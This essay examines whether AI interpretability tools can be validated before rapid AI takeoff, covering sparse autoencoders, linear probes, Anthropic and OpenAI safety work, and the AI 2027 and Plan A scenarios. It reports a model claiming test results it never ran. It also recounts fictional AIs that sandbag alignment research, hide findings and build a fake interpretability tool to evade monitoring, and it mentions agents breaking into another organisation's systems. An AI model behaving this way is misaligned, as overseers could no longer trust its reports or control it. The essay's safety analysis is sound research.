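By September, Anthropic was using a newer tool, a natural language autoencoder, which takes a model's internal activity at one word and describes it in English. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that an AI investigator used the tool to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In one session, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its test runs. According to the tool's description, the model had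 never run those tests. Anyone can check the description in this case, because the model had no means of running code in that session.

Most descriptions are harder to check. In another session, the model gave emotional support to a simulated user, and the tool's output suggested that the model represented the conversation as a graded exercise. Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly discussed whether the conversation was a test, which is weak support for the description. Anthropic acknowledged in April that an earlier tool of this kind could invent details, and the company trusted a description more when the same concept recurred at many words.

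Auditors also have to keep up with new models. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) on 22 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November. An audit that began on 1 September and took as long as the one for Mythos Preview would have ended three weeks after Opus 5.5 came out.

### Eighteen months of sparse autoencoders

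An audit can only be as reliable as its tools, and finding out how reliable the tools are takes much longer than the audit. The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder, the method used to find most of the patterns in the Mythos Preview assessment.

At each layer, a language model represents a word as a list of thousands of numbers. Single numbers rarely mean anything to a person, because the model packs many more concepts into the list than there are places in it. A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack them. It turns the list *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Researchers train it to minimise

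‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. To label a feature, a person or another AI looks at the texts that activate it most strongly. One might respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to hesitation.

The formula rewards only accurate rebuilding with few features, so researchers had to test separately whether the features matched concepts the model actually uses and whether they helped catch a lying model.

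Two groups, one at Anthropic, published the first results for language models in September and October 2023. The features looked meaningful, and the method spread quickly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling it up one of its two main goals. In 2024, Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, which would make these features at most about 3% of the total.

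There were hints of trouble with sparse autoencoders fairly early. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda tried using sparse autoencoder features to steer GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, towards a topic or mood. A single feature for anger worked better than the existing technique, but the sparse autoencoder approach worked slightly worse for weddings. Results like these suggested that sparse autoencoders were useful but uneven, which wasn't a strong reason to stop working on them.

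The decisive tests compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are much simpler. A linear probe multiplies each number in *x* by a weight, adds up the results and gives a probability that, say, a user has harmful intentions. Researchers can train one in minutes from labelled examples. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 26 March 2025) reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes when Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in kinds of prompt not seen in training. The team then moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders.

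That was about eighteen months after the first language-model results. Little of that time went into the test, since the data and the probes were available all along. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from early 2025, points out that few researchers had rigorously compared the method with standard alternatives, even though it had been the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half. Most had measured how accurately it reconstructed the model's activity, which is close to measuring how well the training had worked. The delay came mainly from researchers asking the wrong question, so faster coding would have shortened it only if somebody had also thought to run the comparison.

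The negative results show only that the features add little on several detection tasks, where researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic used them in roughly that way on Mythos Preview, a year after Google DeepMind lost interest in them.

The harder question of whether the features are real was still open in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), which compares the method with random baselines, notes that researchers have no list of a model's true features to check against. By September, the section on model internals in Anthropic's system card relied on the natural language autoencoder instead of sparse autoencoders. That tool has existed for far less time than researchers took to discover the limits of sparse autoencoders.

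### Results that shrank on a second look

The standard way of grading features also turned out to be weaker than it seemed. Because nobody can read 30 million features, researchers have an AI write a label for each one and then score how well the label predicts when the feature will activate. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied this method to models whose internal numbers were random, so they had learned nothing. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for properly trained models, so a high score alone doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned.

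That paper appeared in January 2025, 15 or 16 months after the first sparse autoencoder results for language models. The scores still have some use, since an auditor can't do much with a feature that nobody can describe. But a high average score can't establish that the features play a part in the model's reasoning, and much of the earlier optimism was based on the assumption that it could.

A correction can also come quickly if the original researchers keep working on the question. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* corrected a more favourable post that the same team had published a few months earlier. After that first post, the team tested sparse autoencoders under difficult conditions, such as having little labelled data, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. They called the new results "substantially more negative". Anyone who had based a safety decision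 on the first post would have had the correction within one or two of today's release cycles.

### Can interpretability show that a model is safe?

To show that a model is safe, auditors would have to rule out dangerous aims that they have not found. Amodei, the most prominent optimist about interpretability's role in this, wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also hopes for a check-up, like an MRI scan for AI, that would very probably reveal any of a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he worried that the scan would come too late.

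Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research won't produce highly reliable ways to check or monitor superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or other methods. He once believed that interpretability could do this. One of his reasons is the difficulty of proving a negative. Researchers who search for a mechanism for deception and find none may have missed it, and they can't explain enough of the model's activity to rule that out. He still wants companies to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

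The two positions are partly compatible, because a tool could detect most problems, as Amodei wants by 2027, and still miss the one that matters, which is Nanda's concern. They mainly disagree about how well such a tool will work. Amodei reasons from the speed of recent progress, since researchers had learned within about a year to identify millions of concepts in a model. Nanda looks at what remains unexplained. The history of sparse autoencoders supports him, because the number of features grew enormously but the method still wasn't better at detection than a simple probe.

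Nanda's later statements go further. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of its new programme, recommends choosing a proxy task (a measurable stand-in for a real safety goal) and trying the simplest methods on it before inventing new ones. It advises researchers exploring out of curiosity to set themselves a time limit and then check their findings on a proxy task.

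One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested. Researchers wanted to see how it would behave if it couldn't tell, and adding a suitable pattern to its internal activity worked better than more complicated methods.

Under this programme, researchers would have compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe first, and so found their weakness much sooner. But success on a proxy task shows only that a method is useful on today's models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge every method against simpler alternatives that ignore the model's internals, they will keep the methods that score well rather than those that lead to understanding. It faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of the model's activity produced a given description, and because the description may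 be invented. This seems too harsh on a tool that caught a fabricated test result, but the paper is right that one confirmed case doesn't give an error rate.

Interpretability still has a supporting role in companies' safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about and that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how the company trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability is one part of the alignment assessment. Other claims concern what would happen if the assessment were wrong, and depend on monitoring and security.

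The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Interpretability can help detect this. In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic used internal activity to estimate that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. But Anthropic had not used this method on any earlier model, so it needs validating as well.

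### How long each job has taken

All these durations come from a handful of published cases, which aren't a representative sample. Researchers are more likely to recheck a famous method than an obscure one, and a flawed finding that nobody has corrected yet can't be counted because it has no end date. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than the published ones suggest. But publication dates also overstate working time. The eighteen months for sparse autoencoders include long stretches when nobody was running the decisive test, and the time spent writing up the results. AI could shorten some of these jobs far more than others.

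| Job | Time | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Judging five models from an agent's transcripts | 2 hours at most | Leaves out the agent's running time; the saboteurs weren't hiding, and nobody used interpretability |
| Reviewing Mythos Preview before internal use | 24 hours | The review missed the worst behaviour |
| Assessing Mythos Preview in full, with interpretability | About 6 weeks | Runs from internal release to publication; some testing began earlier, and the work on internals used early versions |
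| Correcting a favourable result on sparse autoencoders | A few months | The same team was already working on the question |
| Finding that scores for feature labels can be high in random models | 15 to 16 months | Counts from the first language-model results, not from when anyone began to check |
| Finding that sparse autoencoders detect harmful intent less well than a simpler method | About 18 months | Mostly waiting for someone to run the comparison |
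| Developing a reliable "MRI for AI" | 5 to 10 years from April 2025 | One person's forecast, from the head of a company that has invested heavily in the idea |
| Showing through interpretability that a model is safe | Not yet done | Nanda doubts that current lines of research can do it reliably for superintelligent AI |

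## Would validation fit inside the interval?

The turning point of *AI 2027* (2025) is an argument over whether to trust an interpretability finding. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the story with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027, six months after building a superhuman coder (SC), the company depends on a model called Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any person, and together 300,000 copies make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

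Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. The staff have some evidence of this:

- Probes keep picking up internal activity linked to deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.
- An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose.
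- The researchers have deliberately built misaligned test models. These models stay misaligned through further training, and the company's methods can't detect it.

None of this is conclusive. The test models show that the company would probably miss a scheming model, but not that Agent-4 is one. The probes give false alarms, so the staff can't rule out that every alarm about Agent-4 is false. Behavioural tests don't help either. They are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. Reverse-engineering Agent-4 is too hard even for Agent-3.

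The probes are right about Agent-4, but nobody has validated them. How much an alarm should worry the company depends on how often the probes go off in harmless models. To use invented figures, suppose the staff had thought there was a 20% chance that Agent-4 was scheming, and the probes go off in 90% of scheming models. An alarm then raises the chance to 31% if the probes also go off in half of harmless models, or to 82% if they go off in only 5% of them. The company could have measured the false alarm rate on earlier models, although the result might not have held for Agent-4.

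### What each ending does with the evidence

In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4. The company's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so the committee can't wait long for better evidence. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to continue. The company makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. About ten experienced alignment researchers work inside the secret project, and AI can code their experiments quickly. But they can't trust Agent-3 to tell a real solution from one that only looks good, so progress still depends on their judgement.

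By November, Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, is working inside the company. It builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Anyone who validated the tool only on known test cases would approve it.

In the slowdown ending, the company first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its total expertise fivefold. They question frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks separately, asking each the same questions about its interpretability research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another.

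The researchers also have a new lie detector, trained on lies that Agent-4 told earlier. Older lie detectors gave so many false alarms that companies ignored them. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret AI models and had hidden its results, and the company shuts Agent-4 down.

The company then builds a weaker model, Safer-1, which reasons in readable English, and uses it to develop better-aligned successors. Safer-4 is superintelligent by April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. AI wrote most of the safety tests for Safer-4, and some people beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind. Lifland told AXRP that all the writers would agree the company could not be very confident of a good outcome.

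### Ten years instead of four months

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a much longer delay, which it recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready.

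The two governments ban rapid takeoffs driven by automated AI research. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the early 2030s, and the governments hold it there until 2040 while people work on safety. *Total research transparency would be nice* identifies the plan's main mechanism as each country letting the other see all of its AI research. The governments start with a crude stopgap deal and improve it later. If the deal breaks down, kill switches let each side destroy computing power that the other has added since signing.

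Openness would also help validation, because outside researchers could repeat a company's tests instead of relying on its summary. The plan would keep AI in Carlsmith's sweet spot for years instead of months, if the sweet spot exists. However, in some takeoff models, AI at the level of top experts is already dangerous, so holding it there for a decade is safe only if people have first made sure they can control it.

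### A rough calculation

Whether validation fits inside the interval depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If the work takes *V* months without AI, and AI does a share *s* of it *k* times faster, then

time needed = V × (1 − s + s/k).

Suppose validation takes 18 months without AI, roughly as long as the field took to learn the limits of sparse autoencoders, and AI does half of the work ten times faster. That half then takes just under a month, while the other half still takes nine, so the total is about ten months.

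In AI 2027's scenario, the superhuman coder arrives five months before the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and nine months before artificial superintelligence (ASI). Validation would take ten months if AI did half the work ten times faster, which is too long for either interval. To finish in nine months, AI would have to do about 56% of the work ten times faster, and to finish in five, about 80%. Speeding up the same half of the work a hundredfold instead would save less than one more month.

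Lifland's December 2025 forecast allows more time. He gave a 30% chance that the interval from automated coder (AC) to ASI would be under one year, and a 60% chance that it would be under three years. Ten months of validation would therefore have a somewhat over 70% chance of fitting inside the interval.

The same calculation gives very different answers for shorter and longer jobs:

| Illustrative job | Time without AI | Time needed | Fits SC to SAR in the story (5 months)? | Fits SC to ASI in the story (9 months)? | Chance of fitting AC to ASI, on Lifland's figures |
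|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of one model, half of it sped up tenfold | 6 weeks | About 3 weeks | Yes | Yes | Nearly certain |
| Test of a new method, half of it sped up tenfold | 18 months | 10 months | No | No | Somewhat over 70% |
| Longer research programme, half of it sped up tenfold | 3 years | 20 months | No | No | A little over 50% |
| The same programme with no speedup | 3 years | 3 years | No | No | 40% |

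All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the share of validation that AI could speed up. The eighteen-month baseline is also questionable, because most of that time passed before anyone ran the decisive comparison. If AI could do 90% of an eighteen-month validation ten times faster, the whole validation would take about three and a half months and fit even between SC and SAR.

The length of the interval is just as uncertain. *AI 2027* estimates that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. At the slowest speed, 25 months would pass between SC and SAR, which is plenty of time for the ten-month job. At the fastest, one month would pass, which is barely enough to audit a single model.

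### What the calculation leaves out

Validation has to finish before a model can subvert the checks, and a model may be able to do that well before superintelligence. In the story, Agent-4 deliberately underperforms on alignment research that might expose it. Agent-4 is a SAR, a milestone reached five months into the nine-month interval. If the deadline came proportionally as far into a slower takeoff, ten months of validation would need an interval of about 18 months. On Lifland's figures, the chance of an interval at least that long is between 50% and 70%.

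A finding also has to hold for later models. OpenAI's experience with chain-of-thought monitoring shows how a useful method can become less reliable. The company avoided training its models' written reasoning directly, so that they would have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI's chief scientist warns in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company can rely on this method less and less. Pachocki's other reason, besides the changes that testers had found in Astra, is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise many of those messages.

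*AI 2027* describes more abrupt changes. Agent-3 can think in long lists of numbers instead of text, and Agent-5 has a substantially new design. A method that worked on the previous model might fail completely on either. Repeating a test should take less time than inventing it, but even routine checks may be too slow to keep up with new releases.

If AI does the validating, people also have to be able to trust its work. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. In the ten-month example, the accelerated half of the job takes AI about 27 days. If people needed three days to check each day's work, and checked the days one after another, the total would rise from about ten months to between twelve and thirteen. More people could share the checking, but the company in the story has few who are qualified.

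A company can get useful work from an AI it doesn't fully trust. In the story, questioning isolated copies works because they can't coordinate their lies. The company can also use a weaker model it trusts to check a stronger one, as it later does with Safer-2 and Safer-3. But if Safer-2 has a flaw that people missed, it may approve the same flaw in Safer-3, and each later model could inherit it.

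### Will AI speed up validation as much as capability research?

In 2026, Anthropic set AI agents to work on an alignment problem with a measurable result, and the agents far outperformed two human researchers. This is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research, but it is less clear how much of validation has a similarly measurable result.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects such results to carry over to the rest of safety research. One reason to agree is that people can often recognise good research that they could not have produced, so their judgements could be used to train AI on problems that have no automatic score. Researchers can also turn some vague questions into measurable ones. For example, they can't directly measure whether a lie detector is trustworthy, but they can count how many planted lies it catches and how often it wrongly flags an honest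 model.

Safety research has also benefited from general progress. Pachocki cites chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only once models could reason in writing. He says OpenAI could probably improve its models' mathematics research by focusing on it, but the company prioritizes AI research, including automated alignment research.

The opposing argument, in line with Carlsmith's worry about uneven progress, is that work without a clear score will lag behind. Pachocki lends support to this concern when he says that current training generally improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A company can usually see whether a new training method produces a better model, but auditors who find nothing wrong with a model get no similar feedback on whether they are right.

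Turning a vague question into a score doesn't always solve the problem. An AI rewarded for catching planted lies might build a detector that recognises how researchers plant lies, and that detector could fail on a model that had learned to lie on its own. Someone would have to anticipate this and design a test for it. The results of Baig and colleagues suggest that AI is still worse than experienced researchers at this kind of judgement.

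Even in AI research generally, agents still need people for much of the harder work. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. But Fortune (2026) reports that a person had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. High-level research planning was a tiny share of the work researchers handed over.

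AI will probably speed up the measurable parts of validation about as much as it speeds up capability research, but it will probably speed up the other parts less, such as deciding which comparisons are worth making. This difference should shrink as AI gets better at choosing safety experiments, though perhaps not until late in the interval.

The result also depends on how much effort companies put into alignment research. In the story, OpenBrain's secret project has 140 capability researchers and ten alignment researchers. If AI made everyone equally productive, capability research would still have fourteen times as many people directing it. A company could change that ratio much more easily than it could make the research less difficult. If interpretability needs fewer large experiments, as Kokotajlo and Lifland think, researchers might get a lot done with even a modest share of a company's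 chips.

### The forecasts assume that nobody stops to check

The main takeoff forecasts don't include time for validation. If a company waited to build its next model until the current one had passed its checks, the interval would be longer than forecast. For example, if the company in *AI 2027* had stopped improving its AI for ten months after building the superhuman coder, superintelligence would have arrived after 19 months instead of nine, and the validation would have finished in time. Comparing validation times with takeoff forecasts therefore shows whether people would have to choose between pausing development and going ahead before validation is finished.

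In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During the pause, it attacked and strengthened its own research systems and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs and gathered evidence of alignment. That run was still on hold on 18 August.

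The two-week pause shows that a leading company will accept some delay, but it came only after the company's agents had broken into another organisation's systems, and it was far shorter than ten months. Continuous monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the amount needed to run the monitored models.

Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring. He also expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. If he is right, validation could be one of the serial bottlenecks that Halstead suspects are missing from the AI Futures Model, and the fastest forecasts would become less likely.

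### Starting earlier or spending a lead

Researchers can begin before the automated coder arrives. An eighteen-month project that started in December 2026 would finish in June 2028 even with no help from AI, around Kokotajlo's April 2026 median estimate for the automated coder's arrival. Unlike a pause, an early start doesn't require a company to give up its position or trust a rival.

The main objection is that the models that matter don't exist yet. A detailed account of one model's internal activity could become worthless if the design changes. Knowledge about the methods should last longer, because a tool that misses planted lies in today's models is unlikely to be reliable on more capable ones. Researchers could also prepare tests to run on each new model and train more people to judge the results. In the story, the company doesn't bring in more experts until October 2027, by which time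 it already has a superhuman AI researcher working against it.

A leading company could also use its lead for validation, but the lead may be far too short. To finish the eighteen-month job within a two-month lead, AI would have to do about 99% of it ten times faster. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario, has the leading company only one month ahead of two strong rivals, which seemed more realistic given how close the competition was at the start of 2026. The company could not finish the job in a month even if AI did all of it ten times faster.

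In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company spends October training a weaker but safer model and has lost its lead by December. It pulls ahead again only because the American government has made five trailing companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

A lead is also useful only if a company knows what to do with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, believes the company is trying its best, but he wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He made the comment, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), in support of a colleague who was leaving over the company's role in the race. Without a plan, a few extra months might improve audits of existing models without giving the company good reason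 to trust the next one.

### Agreeing to a pause

Many AI leaders now want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, because they don't think one company can safely slow down alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a serious objection to a pause by one country, but it has less force against Plan A, in which both countries slow down together. Each would still need a way to catch the other cheating.

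Of the agreements *AI 2027* suggests, the easiest to verify would require both countries to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors check. Each would still suspect the other of hiding some. *AI 2027* estimates that a secret cluster with 5% of the previous computing power could do research at roughly 5% of the previous speed. At that rate, a nine-month takeoff would last fifteen years, so even imperfect enforcement could leave plenty of time for validation. In the story, the two governments discuss an agreement in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither trusts the other or wants to appear to give in.

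Better algorithms could make a secret project much more dangerous. In a discussion of Plan A on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, nearly the opposite of Plan A's openness. A writer at AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the evidence that a system is safe. Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms but allows computing power to keep growing, so a breakthrough that happened anyway would have a larger effect.

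If the deal collapsed, takeoff could therefore be faster than if nobody had paused. The kill switches are meant to reduce this danger, but they would have to work during a crisis between two rival powers. One contributor to the project prefers restricting the supply of chips to trying to stop algorithmic progress, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The scenario also describes a stricter option called Plan S, which people in the discussion associate with a delay of more than 25 years. One of the writers said Plan S might be better than Plan A.

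A ten-year delay would leave time for six eighteen-month validation projects in a row, without any speedup from AI. It would also cover 2030 to 2035, when Amodei expects interpretability to provide a reliable "MRI for AI". Even if the deal collapsed after three years, researchers would have had time to finish the longest job in the table at human speed.
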